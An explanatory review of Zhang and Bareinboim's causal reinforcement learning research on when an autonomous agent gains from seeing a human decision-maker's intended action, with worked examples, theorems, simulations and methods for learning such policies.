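# Zhang and Bareinboim on When Autonomous Agents Can Replace Humans in the Loop

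## The question, the model and the two agents compared

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. People often speed this up by demonstrating the task or criticising the agent's attempts as it makes them. Most research on keeping a "human in the loop" concerns this learning phase, and it tends to imply that the human has nothing left to offer once the agent has a complete and correct model of its surroundings. Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, challenge that implication. They ask whether the person who used to make the decisions is still useful after the agent has learned how the world works.

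Zhang and Bareinboim answer that a doctor can be useful because she sees things the hospital's software doesn't record. For example, she may notice that a patient is in low spirits, which the software has no field for. The prescription she intends to write may then partly reflect the patient's mood. Software that reads it before anyone acts on it can recover some of the missing information, even if the doctor prescribes badly.

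### Repeated decisions

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses a shop's inventory manager as a running example. Each day the manager sees how full the stockroom is (the state, s) and either orders more goods or doesn't (the action, x). The shop's profit that day is the reward, y. Tomorrow's stock depends on today's stock, today's order and chance. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every situation the manager might face.

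The problem is a Markov decision process (MDP) if, given the current state and action, earlier history doesn't improve the prediction of the next state and reward. The best policy then needs to look only at the current state, and standard algorithms can find it.

The decisions may go on forever, so one needs a way to add up an endless stream of rewards. The usual way is discounting: a number γ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward more the further off it lies. The total is

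V = E[y₁ + γy₂ + γ²y₃ + …],

where E stands for the average over chance. A shop that expects a profit of 0.1 every day, with γ = 0.9, has a total of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. The best policy is the one with the highest V.

In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent gets only partial information about the state at each step. It has to keep a probability distribution over the possible states and update it after every action and observation. Planning this way is much harder in general, and it is useful only if earlier observations carry information about what is currently hidden.

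### Seeing, doing and imagining

An unobserved confounder, u, is a factor that the machine cannot observe and that influences both the human's choice and the outcome. Because of confounders, watching people act can mislead us about the effects of their actions.

Zhang and Bareinboim use structural causal models, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In such a model, background variables get their values from outside the model, with certain probabilities. Every other variable has an equation stating how its causes produce it. To find the effect of an action, one replaces the equation that normally sets the action with a fixed value and recomputes everything that depends on the action.

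Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with a small clinic. The unobserved factor is the patient's age, on a scale from 0 to 1, with all ages equally common. Physicians give treatment A to patients aged 0.8 or above and treatment B to everyone else. The model doesn't specify how much worse B is, so suppose the difference is 0.2. Then a patient on A recovers if younger than 0.4, and a patient on B only if younger than 0.2.

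An observer of this clinic sees that none of the patients on A recover, because they are all old, while a quarter of those on B do, so B looks better. But if everyone gets the same treatment, whatever the physicians think, A does better, with 40% recovering on A and 20% on B.

A counterfactual question is narrower and concerns only the patients to whom a physician is about to give B. What percentage of them would recover if they got A instead? They are all younger than 0.8, and half of them are younger than 0.4, so the answer is 50%. Neither the watcher nor the experimenter has measured that figure.

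Ordinarily nobody can check such an answer directly, because a patient who has taken B cannot go back and take A. Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017), in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, suggest getting around this by intercepting the decision after the person has reached it and before anyone carries it out. They call this intercepted decision the person's "intent" and treat it as a proxy for whatever hidden factors shaped it.

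### The model, and who sees what

Zhang and Bareinboim's main model is an MDP with unobserved confounders, or MDPUC. Each step runs as follows:

1. The world is in state s, and chance draws a fresh u, independent of all earlier ones.
2. The human observes both and forms an intended action, x′ = π_h(s, u), where π_h is the human's policy.
3. Somebody carries out an executed action, x.
4. The reward and the next state follow from s, x and u.

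Before automation, x and x′ are the same, because the human does what she intends. The human and the machine have the same goal and act in the same environment. They differ only in what they can observe. The machine has the rules that generate rewards and states, but it never observes the current value of u.

Two kinds of machine could take over the third step. The experimental agent, the paper's name for a fully autonomous one, looks at the state and ignores the human: x = π(s). It behaves like the organiser of a clinical trial, who assigns treatments regardless of what the doctors would have chosen. The counterfactual agent also sees the intended action, so its policy is x = π(s, x′). It can do what the human intends or something else. Since it is also free to disregard x′ altogether, its best policy never does worse than the experimental agent's. (In more general models both agents may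 use their whole history of states and actions, and the counterfactual agent may use past intentions too.)

For a single decision, the experimental agent ranks actions by E[Y_x | s], the average reward from doing x in state s. The counterfactual agent ranks them by

E[Y_x | s, x′].

This expression means "the average reward one would get by doing x, given that the state is s and the human is about to do x′". The subscript x on Y is the action under consideration, and the x′ after the bar is the action the human has decided to take. The expression is mainly of interest when the two actions differ.

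A simple identity connects the two rankings:

E[Y_x | s] = Σ P(x′ | s) · E[Y_x | s, x′], summing over the possible intentions x′.

The experimental agent therefore averages over cases that the counterfactual agent can tell apart. If an action helps in some of those cases and harms in others, the effects can cancel out in the average.

### A physician who always chooses wrong

Zhang and Bareinboim build their main example so that this happens. At each of a patient's regular hospital visits, a physician measures the patient's level of corticosteroids, a group of hormones, as low (s = 0) or high (s = 1). She gives a drug (x = 1) or withholds it (x = 0), then records whether the patient is healthy (y = 1) or not (y = 0).

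The physician also observes the patient's mood (m = 0 for positive, 1 for negative) and wealth (e = 0 for wealthy, 1 for poor). The hospital wants to automate the treatment, but the machine cannot observe mood or wealth because of privacy concerns, so u is the pair (m, e). Each of the four combinations has probability 1/4.

The physician's rule is x′ = s XOR m XOR e, so she gives the drug when an odd number of the three values are 1. The last two columns below show the probability of a healthy score without and with the drug.

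| Steroid level s | Mood m | Wealth e | Physician intends x′ | Healthy, no drug | Healthy, drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

In every row the physician picks the worse option. She averages 0.25 when the steroid level is low and 0.15 when it is high.

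A machine that ignores her cannot benefit from this. At a low steroid level, the average health score is (0.2 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3)/4 = 0.55 if the machine withholds the drug and (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.8)/4 = 0.55 if it gives the drug. At a high level, both options average 0.45. The machine's choice therefore makes no difference to today's average health score at either level.

Suppose the machine can now see what the physician is about to do. If the steroid level is low and she is about to withhold the drug, her rule implies that m and e are equal, so the patient is either cheerful and wealthy or gloomy and poor, with equal probability. The drug gives a 0.9 chance of a healthy score in the first case and 0.8 in the second. Giving the drug therefore yields E[Y₁ | s = 0, x′ = 0] = 0.85, compared with 0.25 for withholding it as she intends.

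If she is about to give the drug, m and e must differ, and withholding it also yields 0.85. At a high steroid level, doing the opposite of what she intends yields 0.75, while doing what she intends yields 0.15. The best policy is therefore always to do the opposite. The experimental agent misses this policy because, by the identity above, either action yields half of 0.25 plus half of 0.85, which is 0.55.

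The machine can still tell only whether m and e match, not whether the patient is cheerful or rich, but that is enough to determine the better treatment in this example. Doing the opposite picks the better entry in every row, so an agent that observed the patient's mood and wealth could do no better.

The case is contrived. The physician's errors are perfectly regular, and her intentions would be less useful if her errors were haphazard. The model also draws a new value for the patient's wealth at every visit. Real wealth persists, so a machine that kept a record of earlier health scores could begin to infer it without asking anyone.

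### Experiment 1

Over a series of visits, the drug also affects the steroid level. A low level stays low at the next visit with probability 0.9 without the drug and 0.7 with it. A high level falls with probability 0.3 without the drug and 0.8 with it. Zhang and Bareinboim simulated five policies on this example, with γ = 0.99 and the full model available for planning.

| Policy | Healthy score at low level | Healthy score at high level | Cumulative reward (units of 10,000) |
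|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.4649 |
| Random | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.2147 |
| Autonomous, MDP planning | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.2162 |
| Autonomous, POMDP planning | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.2164 |
| Counterfactual agent | 0.85 | 0.75 | 1.965 |

*Human-Assisted Agent for Sequential Decision-Making*, a 2017 workshop paper by Zhang and Bareinboim with the same physician and the same probabilities, defines cumulative reward as the total over 250 episodes. The later paper's figures fit that definition. The random policy's 12,147 is about 49 per episode, close to the 52 that a steady reward of 0.52 per visit would total when discounted at 0.99.

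The counterfactual agent earns about 62% more than the best autonomous policy by using advice from a physician who earns well under half as much as random choice. POMDP planning barely changes the autonomous result because mood and wealth are drawn independently at random on each visit. Past visits therefore give no information about their current values, and extra computation cannot make up for that.

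Zhang and Bareinboim describe the autonomous policies as coinciding with random choice, which is nearly right. An autonomous agent can do slightly better than chance because patients do better at a low steroid level and the drug affects that level. Its best policy is to withhold the drug when the level is low and give it when the level is high. The level is then low at eight visits in nine, and the long-run average is about 0.54 healthy scores per visit. Under random treatment, the level is low at eleven visits in fifteen, and the average is about 0.52. By these probabilities, the autonomous agent should beat chance by about 3%, but the reported totals differ by only 0.1%. Zhang and Bareinboim do not comment on this discrepancy, which is small compared with the counterfactual agent's lead.

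Zhang and Bareinboim chose the probabilities themselves, so their experiment establishes that a large gap is possible, but no simulation of this kind can show how often one occurs in real hospitals.

### How the work developed

The idea comes from *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015), which studied "bandit" problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly among machines with unknown payouts and no choice affects later rounds. In its example, a casino sets payouts according to whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machine is blinking. Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time, players whom an inspector sends to a random machine win 30%, and gamblers who went against their inclination would win 45%. The 2017 workshop paper extended the idea to decisions with lasting consequences and introduced the physician. It called the two agents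 "human-assisted" and "human-replacing", and its simulation showed the same pattern with somewhat higher totals (2.0211 against 1.3076, in the same units). *Characterizing the Limits of Autonomous Systems* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018), a short abstract for the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, renamed them "counterfactual" and "experimental" and presented the choice between them as a trade-off between autonomy and performance. A full technical report followed in June 2020, and Zhang and Bareinboim published the paper at the first Conference on Causal Learning and Reasoning (CLeaR) in April 2022. In June 2026 Bareinboim and colleagues restated the theory within a much longer treatment of causal reinforcement learning, replacing the physician with the inventory manager. In places, the 2026 text also changes the notation, putting the prime on the executed action instead of the intended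 one.

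## When the human can be removed without loss

In the medical example, a machine that ignores the physician gives up a large gain. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that seeing the human's intention never lowers the best reward a machine can achieve (Corollary 6). They also prove that seeing it doesn't raise that reward if nothing hidden from the machine influences the human's choice (Theorem 7).

Both results also hold for dynamic structural causal models (DSCMs), a wider class than the MDPUC. In a DSCM, the hidden factor can persist from one step to the next, and earlier actions can change it. For example, a patient's wealth could carry over between visits, and an expensive drug could reduce it.

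### Corollary 6: seeing the intention never hurts

The reason is the same as in the MDPUC: the counterfactual agent can ignore the intentions and copy the experimental agent's best policy, so its own best policy must earn at least as much. If V_exp and V_ctf are the highest expected totals that the two agents can reach, then

V_exp ≤ V_ctf.

This argument does not depend on the human's skill, but it does depend on knowing the model, because the result compares the best possible policies. An agent with only a small sample to learn from could misjudge what each intention implies, and might then do worse than if it had ignored the human.

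Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, prove the same inequality for a single decision. They also show that the counterfactual agent's best policy never does worse than the human, because the agent can always choose to do what the human intends. The experimental agent has no such guarantee. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026) point out in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* that even a treatment rule learned from a large, perfectly run experiment can do worse than doctors who have relevant information that the experiment didn't record.

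### Theorem 7: when the intention adds nothing

Suppose the human decides using only the state s, which the machine also sees, and perhaps some random noise ε that is independent of everything else in the model. The human's decision is then x′ = π_h(s, ε). For example, a physician might decide based on the steroid level and toss a coin in doubtful cases.

The coin has nothing to do with the patient's health, so E[Y_x | s, x′] = E[Y_x | s] for every intention x′. Both agents therefore rank the actions the same way when there is only a single decision.

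Repeated decisions take more care, because the counterfactual agent may use the whole record of past intentions. The proof shows that the experimental agent can get by with made-up ones:

1. Take the counterfactual agent's best policy.
2. Give the experimental agent a random device that, in each state s, produces a pretend intention with the same probabilities P(x′ | s) as the human's real ones.
3. Let the experimental agent follow the counterfactual agent's policy, using the pretend intentions wherever the policy calls for real ones.
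4. Real and pretend intentions both depend only on the current state and on independent chance. They carry no further information about u, and they affect rewards and later states only through the executed action. States, actions and rewards therefore have the same probabilities in both cases, and the two agents earn the same on average.
5. The experimental agent's policy is now random. Its expected total is an average over fixed policies, one for each possible run of the device, and at least one of those fixed policies does as well as the average.

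So V_exp is at least V_ctf, and by Corollary 6 the two are equal. The device is needed only for the proof. In practice the designer can plan for the experimental agent directly, without knowing anything about the human's habits.

Zhang and Bareinboim give an equivalent proof, which sums the intentions out of the formula for expected reward. They swap the labels on the two agents' formulas, but this mistake doesn't affect the result.

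### Hidden information without a gain

Zhang and Bareinboim describe human advice as "indispensable if it possesses some information about latent states", meaning the hidden factors. In their conclusion, they recommend keeping the human in the loop as long as the human has access to information about the task.

This doesn't follow from Theorem 7, which gives a condition under which the human can safely be removed but doesn't imply a loss whenever that condition fails. Zhang and Bareinboim were more careful in their 2018 abstract, writing that human input "should generally be considered".

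The size of the loss from a single decision is easy to write down. It is the counterfactual agent's best average reward minus the experimental agent's:

gain = Σ P(x′) · max_x E[Y_x | x′] − max_x E[Y_x], summing over the possible intentions x′.

If the machine also sees a state s, every term is conditional on s. In the sum, the machine chooses the best action for each intention, while in the term after the minus sign it uses one action for all of them. The gain is therefore zero exactly when a single action is best, or tied for best, for every intention.

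Keeping the human may bring no gain even when there is confounding. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are robust (u = 1) and half are frail (u = 0). The physician can tell them apart, but the machine can't. She gives a drug only to robust patients, so x′ = u. The probability of recovery is 0.3 + 0.2x + 0.4u.

| Patient | Physician intends | Recovers, no drug | Recovers, drug |
|---|---|---|---|
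| Frail (u = 0) | No drug | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Robust (u = 1) | Drug | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The confounding is severe. Someone who only watched the physician would see 90% of treated patients and 30% of untreated patients recover, and might credit the drug with a 60-point improvement, when its true effect is 20 points. The physician's intention also reveals u perfectly.

The drug is the better choice for everyone. A machine averages 0.7 whether it gives the drug to every patient or consults the physician first, so the gain from consulting her is 0. The physician averages only 0.6, because she withholds the drug from frail patients who would benefit from it. The hospital could stop consulting her without loss, although she knows something important that the machine doesn't.

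The drug would still be best for both kinds of patient if each of the four probabilities in the table shifted by less than 0.1 in either direction, so "indispensable" can't be defended by dismissing such cases as coincidences.

Wang, Shi and Qi (2022), in *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction*, give the exact condition for a strict gain in a single decision between two actions. In some state, the human must sometimes intend each action, and switching from the first action to the second must help under one intention and harm under the other.

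Zhang and Bareinboim's toy example includes a wide range of cases where there is confounding but seeing the human's choice doesn't help the machine, although they don't remark on it. A hidden factor u is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the human's choice matches it with probability q. Given the rewards, the machine should change its action only if the probability that u = 1 falls below 0.3. Without the human, that probability is 0.5. Seeing the human's choice moves it to q or 1 − q. If q is 0.6, the machine's estimate becomes 0.6 or 0.4, and neither is low enough to change its action. For every q from 0.3 to 0.7, its average reward is 0.4 with or without the human. The human's choice raises the reward only when it is informative enough to change the machine's action, as it is at q = 0.8, where the reward is 0.6, and at q = 1, where it is 1.0.

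When decisions repeat, the comparison must include future rewards. In an MDPUC, the human is redundant if, in every state the machine reaches, the same action gives the highest total of present and future reward whatever the human intends. An intention that makes no difference to the current reward could still matter because it carries information about the next state.

However, if seeing the human's intention does raise the best achievable reward, Theorem 7 implies that something hidden is influencing the human. Stensrud and colleagues suggest using the single-decision version of this result to test for unmeasured confounding.

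### How to read the paper's ticks and crosses

Zhang and Bareinboim summarise their results in a table, where a tick means that an agent can do as well as the counterfactual agent. The counterfactual agent therefore gets its ticks by definition.

| Class of model | Can u influence the human? | Experimental agent | Counterfactual agent | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPUC⁻ | No | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
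| MDPUC | Yes | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| MDPUC⁺ (hidden factors also affect the current state) | Yes | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| DSCM⁻ | No | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| DSCM | Yes | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |

The experimental agent's ticks apply to every model in the class, since Theorem 7 covers them all. Its crosses can only mean that it loses in at least one model of the class. The medical example is an MDPUC in which the experimental agent loses, so it justifies the cross for MDPUCs, and also those for MDPUC⁺ and DSCM, which include MDPUCs as special cases. The hospital with frail and robust patients is also an MDPUC, with only one state, but there the experimental agent loses nothing.

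In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use the word "admits" to mark this distinction. They study diagrams of which variables affect which, and say that a diagram admits value of information for a variable if observing the variable would help in at least one model that fits the diagram. For single decisions, they prove that a test identifies exactly these variables. They also note that a connection in the diagram doesn't guarantee any change in the reward an agent can attain.

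If Zhang and Bareinboim's table shows a tick, a designer can remove the human based on the diagram alone. A cross means that the diagram allows for a loss, so the designer needs numbers before deciding.

### Information matters, and accuracy doesn't

The physician in the medical example is always wrong, and her intentions are very useful. Zhang and Bareinboim don't work out what happens if she is wrong only some of the time, but the answer follows from their table of probabilities.

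Suppose she picks the worse action with probability p, whatever the patient's mood and wealth. At a low steroid level, the better action gives an average health score of 0.85 and the worse one 0.25. If the machine does what she intends, it gets 0.85(1 − p) + 0.25p. If it does the opposite, it gets 0.85p + 0.25(1 − p). The larger of these is 0.55 + 0.6|p − 1/2|, while a machine that ignores her gets 0.55. At a high steroid level every score is 0.10 lower and the difference is the same. The gain in each visit's health score is therefore

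0.6 × |p − 1/2|.

| Chance she is wrong, p | Physician alone | Machine ignoring her | Machine using her intention | Gain over ignoring her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

*Scores at a low steroid level, calculated from Zhang and Bareinboim's probabilities.*

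A physician who is always wrong is as useful to the machine as one who is always right, as long as she keeps choosing the same way after the machine starts to overrule her. The machine follows her choice if her probability of error, p, is below one half and reverses it if p is above one half. Laurendeau and colleagues likewise note that the best rule can be to always do the opposite of what the human chooses.

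A physician is useless if she is right only half the time, midway between always wrong and always right. She may know exactly how cheerful and how rich her patient is, but her intention gives no information about which treatment is better. The same is true of a physician who notices the patient's mood but prescribes the drug to everybody. A human's hidden information is useful only if it affects what she intends to do.

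For p ≤ 1/2, the hospital could get the same health scores by leaving the physician in charge, since the machine can do no better than follow her. The machine improves on her only when she is wrong more often than right.

Real decision-makers may handle some cases well and others badly. Raghavan and Bareinboim, in *Counterfactual Realizability and Decision-Making*, simulate a drug court in which a judge sends offenders to counselling or peer support. Success means not reoffending within three months. The judge succeeds with 75% of high-risk offenders but 25% of low-risk ones, while sending everyone to counselling succeeds 60% of the time in both groups.

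The best policy follows the judge on high-risk offenders and does the opposite of what the judge intends for low-risk ones. It succeeds 75% of the time, compared with 63% for following the judge on high-risk offenders and sending all low-risk ones to counselling. Compared with counselling for everyone, using the judge's intentions raises the success rate by 15 percentage points in each group, including the one that the judge handles badly. Zhang and Bareinboim chose the numbers to produce this result. They describe counterfactual strategies in general as "at least as good (and often better)", so in some cases there may be no gain.

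### The 2026 restatement

Bareinboim and colleagues restate Corollary 6 as Theorem 15 for a single decision and Theorem 16 for MDPs with hidden factors. After each theorem, they explain that the two agents do equally well if there is no unobserved confounding.

For a single decision, their argument is a shorter version of the argument about pretend intentions. Without confounding, the human's intention is independent of the outcome each action would produce. Any counterfactual policy π(x | x′) therefore has the same expected reward as the experimental policy π(x) = Σ P(x′) π(x | x′), which averages over the intentions. In an MDP the same holds within each state, and observing the intention has "no value of information".

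This condition is easier to satisfy than Theorem 7's. Suppose the physician prescribes more freely when the ward is busy, the machine can't tell how busy it is, and busyness doesn't affect anyone's health. A hidden factor then influences her choice, so Theorem 7 doesn't apply unless busyness is counted as noise. But busyness doesn't cause confounding, so the 2026 condition holds. The 2026 results are narrower in another way, because they cover only hidden factors that are redrawn at random at each step, while Theorem 7 also allows factors that persist.

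The accompanying casino example misstates the winning rate for a policy that ignores the gambler's inclination. The text gives 15%, but its payout table implies (0.15 + 0.45)/2 = 0.30, as in the 2015 paper. By the gain formula, taking the inclination into account adds 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 per round, half of what the text implies.

Bareinboim and colleagues claim only that the two agents perform equally well when confounding is absent. They don't claim that confounding always makes the human valuable, and it doesn't in the example of the drug that helps both frail and robust patients.

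## Computing and learning a policy that uses the human's intention

A hospital that keeps the physician because her intentions are informative must still decide how the machine should use them. If the machine has a complete model of the problem, it only has to plan. Otherwise, it must first learn how well each treatment works for each intention, and ordinary data may not contain this information.

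### Planning with the intention as part of the state

Planning in an MDP requires a summary of the present that makes earlier history irrelevant. The state s is enough for a machine that ignores the human. A counterfactual agent also sees x′, so the natural candidate for its summary is the pair (s, x′).

Zhang and Bareinboim call an environment counterfactually Markov if an agent that knows the current state and the human's current intention can't better predict the reward, the next state or the next intention by also knowing earlier states, intentions and actions.

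They prove in Theorem 10 that the MDPUC has this property. An intention carries information about the current u, which affects the current reward and the next state but has no direct effect after that. The next intention depends on the next state and a fresh u, so old intentions carry information about hidden values that no longer matter.

By Proposition 11, the agent can then treat (s, x′) as the state of an ordinary MDP. Let Q(s, x′, x) be the highest total reward it can expect if it executes x now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Then

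Q(s, x′, x) = E[Y_x | s, x′] + γ · E[the largest Q available at the next state and intention].

The second average is also conditional on s, x′ and x. A standard algorithm starts from a guess for every Q and recomputes them all until they stop changing. The best policy picks the action with the largest Q.

The medical example has four pairs of steroid level and intention. Reversing the physician's intention raises today's average score by 0.60, but it sometimes worsens the steroid level. If the machine always reverses the intention, starting at a low level gives a total score about 0.13 higher than starting at a high one. Giving the drug at a low level reduces the chance of staying low from 0.9 to 0.7, which lowers the total score by about 0.03. Withholding it at a high level reduces the chance of a fall from 0.8 to 0.3, which lowers the total score by about 0.07. Both reductions are far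 smaller than the 0.60 gain, so the machine should always reverse the intention.

Bareinboim and colleagues solve their inventory problem in the same way. Doing the opposite of what the manager intends earns 0.9 a day on average, and following the manager earns 0.1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, always doing the opposite is worth 9 in total. They list a Q-value of 1 for following the manager, but that is the total from following the manager forever. By their own equation, following the manager today and doing the opposite from then on is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2, though the best policy is the same with either value.

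### When the hidden factor also affects the current state

The method can fail in an MDPUC⁺, where hidden factors also affect the current state. Zhang and Bareinboim prove this (Proposition 9) with an example in which every variable is 0 or 1. At each step t there are two hidden values, aₜ and bₜ, each equal to 0 with probability 0.6. The rules are:

- First state: s₁ = a₁
- Intention: x′ₜ = sₜ XOR aₜ XOR bₜ
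- Next state: sₜ₊₁ = sₜ XOR xₜ XOR bₜ XOR aₜ₊₁

An agent that remembers everything can work out the hidden values one by one:

1. The first state equals a₁. In the formula for x′₁, s₁ and a₁ cancel, so the first intention equals b₁.
2. After executing x₁, the agent knows every term in the formula for s₂ except a₂, so seeing s₂ reveals a₂. The second intention then reveals b₂.
3. The only unknown in the formula for s₃ is a₃. The agent can guess that it is 0 and predict s₃ correctly 60% of the time.

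An agent that remembers only s₂ and x′₂ can tell whether a₂ and b₂ are equal, but it can't be sure of either value. In the 48% of cases where they differ, b₂ is almost equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent predicts s₃ barely better than chance. The pair (s, x′) is therefore not enough, and the agent benefits from remembering earlier history.

A machine that ignores the human doesn't have this problem. It never observes the human's intentions, so the hidden values act as fresh noise, and the current state contains all the information it can use. Observing the intention never lowers the best achievable reward, but it can make an easy planning problem hard.

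Bareinboim and colleagues' general definition of an MDPUC lets the same hidden factor affect the current state, the intention and the reward, which would break the Markov property. Their inventory example instead uses the 2022 timing for the hidden factor, so the calculation above is sound.

For MDPUC⁺ and for DSCMs in general, Zhang and Bareinboim fall back on a POMDP. The true state is (s, u), and the agent observes (s, x′). It keeps a probability for each possible u and updates these probabilities at every step (Theorem 13):

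1. It uses the model to predict the next s and u from its current probabilities and the action it executed.
2. It sees the new state and intention, and discards predictions with a different state.
3. It multiplies each remaining probability by the chance that the human would form this intention given that s and u, then rescales so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a hidden trait is present in half of all patients and stays the same between visits with probability 0.9. The physician's intention matches the trait with probability 0.8, and neither treatments nor states provide any information about it. If she intends the drug at the first visit, the probability that the trait is present rises from 0.5 to 0.8. By the second visit, it has fallen to 0.74 because the trait may have changed. It then rises to 0.92 if she intends the drug again and falls to 0.42 if she doesn't.

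This fallback requires the agent to know how the human would choose for every value of u, which the agent never observes, and to plan for a continuous range of probabilities. The update also does not use past rewards, although a patient's earlier health scores would be further evidence about a trait that persists. A designer could add past rewards to the observations.

### What records and trials can establish

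To learn the best policy for an MDPUC, the machine needs E[Y_x | s, x′] and the matching next-state probabilities for every combination of state, intention and action.

When x = x′, hospital records from before automation are enough. The physician did what she intended, so the average outcome of the patients she treated with x is the required figure.

When x and x′ differ, the records contain no such cases. An ordinary randomised trial does include patients who got a treatment their physician wouldn't have chosen, but nobody noted which patients they were. With only two actions, the machine can find the answer by subtraction:

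E[Y_x | s, x′] = (E[Y_x | s] − P(x | s) · E[Y | s, x]) / P(x′ | s).

The first term on the right comes from the trial and the rest come from the records. At a low steroid level in the medical example, a trial that gives everyone the drug finds an average score of 0.55. The physician would have given the drug to half of these patients anyway, and her records show that they average 0.25. The other half must therefore average

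(0.55 − 0.5 × 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.85.

With three or more actions, subtraction leaves too many unknowns. Suppose a physician chooses treatments A, B and C equally often, and A has a 50% success rate both in a trial and among the patients she gives it to. Then A must also average 50% among the patients for whom she intends B or C. But it might succeed for 90% of the B group and 10% of the C group, or the other way round, and records and trials together aren't enough to tell which.

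Stensrud and colleagues develop the two-treatment case for medicine. They call a treatment rule "superoptimal" if it makes the best use of both the patient's recorded characteristics and the doctor's intended treatment. They prove that data which identify the average effect of each treatment, together with ordinary records, also identify the superoptimal rule.

Researchers can sometimes get the averages without a trial by using an "instrument", something that changes who gets treated but has no other connection to the outcome. A shortage of beds, for example, might keep some patients out of intensive care without otherwise affecting their health.

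Stensrud and colleagues also give a shortcut that avoids the subtraction. The machine should follow an intention x′ if current practice does at least as well as giving everyone the other treatment. The two policies differ only for patients whose doctor intends x′, so comparing the policies' overall averages shows which treatment is better for those patients. In the medical example, giving everyone the same treatment does better than current practice, whichever treatment it is, so the machine should reverse both of the physician's intentions.

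The records and the trial must cover the same kind of patients, and the doctors must keep deciding as they did before. Stensrud and colleagues suggest meeting the first condition with a trial in which one group goes to intensive care, one doesn't, and doctors decide for the third. The second condition may fail once doctors learn how a machine uses their intentions. A doctor who hears that her choices are usually wrong will probably change them, and a machine that keeps reversing her choices will then do harm.

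### Counterfactual randomization

A more direct method also works with any number of actions. It randomises the treatment after recording what the human was about to do:

1. The machine records the state s.
2. The human decides what to do, and the machine records this intention, x′, before anyone acts on it.
3. The machine picks an action x at random and executes it.
4. It records the reward and the next state.
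5. After many repetitions, it averages the results separately for each combination of s, x′ and x.

These averages estimate E[Y_x | s, x′] directly. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that people often change their minds while deliberating, so the machine must record the final decision. If it interrupts too early, it may record a passing thought that has little to do with what the person would have done.

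The machine can gradually favour the actions that work best for each intention instead of randomising evenly throughout. In bandit problems, Bareinboim and colleagues do this by running a separate copy of a standard learning algorithm for each intention. With K actions and T rounds, the total shortfall from the best policy grows no faster than K√(T log T), up to a constant factor, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

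A learner that ignores intentions may fall short by a fixed amount in every round, however long it runs. Bareinboim and colleagues say this loss can be at least 0.5 per round and refer to their casino example, but the loss there is only 0.15. A loss of 0.5 is possible in a simpler game, where a gambler is inclined to play each of two machines half the time and would always win by playing the other one.

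In Experiment 2, Zhang and Bareinboim tested learning in the medical example. Both agents used MORMAX, an algorithm that assigns an action a high value until the agent has tried it often enough to estimate its value reliably.

| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Physician | 19.19 |
| Random | 49.22 |
| Autonomous learner | 50.19 |
| Counterfactual learner | 79.28 |
| Counterfactual learner, started with 5,000 observational samples | 79.24 |

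These figures must be totals per episode, since the score for a single visit is at most 1. The observational samples made no real difference to the final reward, but they cut the time to convergence from 25 episodes to 2. The samples supply the averages for cases where the machine does what the physician intends. Here those averages are very low, which probably led the learner to choose the opposite action immediately. Records of a competent physician would identify good actions, but the learner might still take time to test the alternatives.

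Most of the evidence for the method comes from simulations like this one. A UCLA thesis on decisions that take intentions into account, *A Framework for Empirical Counterfactuals, or For All Intents, a Purpose*, also includes experiments with human subjects.

### Two physicians can reveal what one cannot

In *Counterfactual Randomization*, Forney and Bareinboim (2019) add the method to a clinical trial in which two drugs each cure 70% of patients. Two hidden factors matter: whether the patient is well off, and whether the patient asked for a particular drug. One physician's choice of drug depends on both factors, and the other's depends only on wealth. The four combinations of the two physicians' intentions are equally common.

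| First physician intends | Second physician intends | Recover on drug 0 | Recover on drug 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70% | 90% |
| 0 | 1 | 70% | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 80% | 70% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 70% |

The first physician's intentions are useless by themselves, because each drug cures 70% of her patients whichever one she intends to give. Her records also match the trial exactly. A machine that uses only the second physician's intentions can cure 72.5% of patients. Using both physicians' intentions, it can cure 77.5%, because together they reveal both hidden factors.

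A hospital that tested the first physician alone would find no confounding and no reason to consult her. But a second opinion adds nothing if the second physician decides exactly as the first does. Forney and Bareinboim therefore group physicians whose intentions agree across the same patients and treat each group as one source of advice.

### Which counterfactual actions are possible

Counterfactual randomization works because recording an intention doesn't prevent the machine from executing a different action. Many other counterfactual quantities can't be measured this way. Raghavan and Bareinboim call a distribution "realizable" if an experimenter can physically draw samples from it. Drawing samples from a distribution is different from calculating it from other data, as in the subtraction above.

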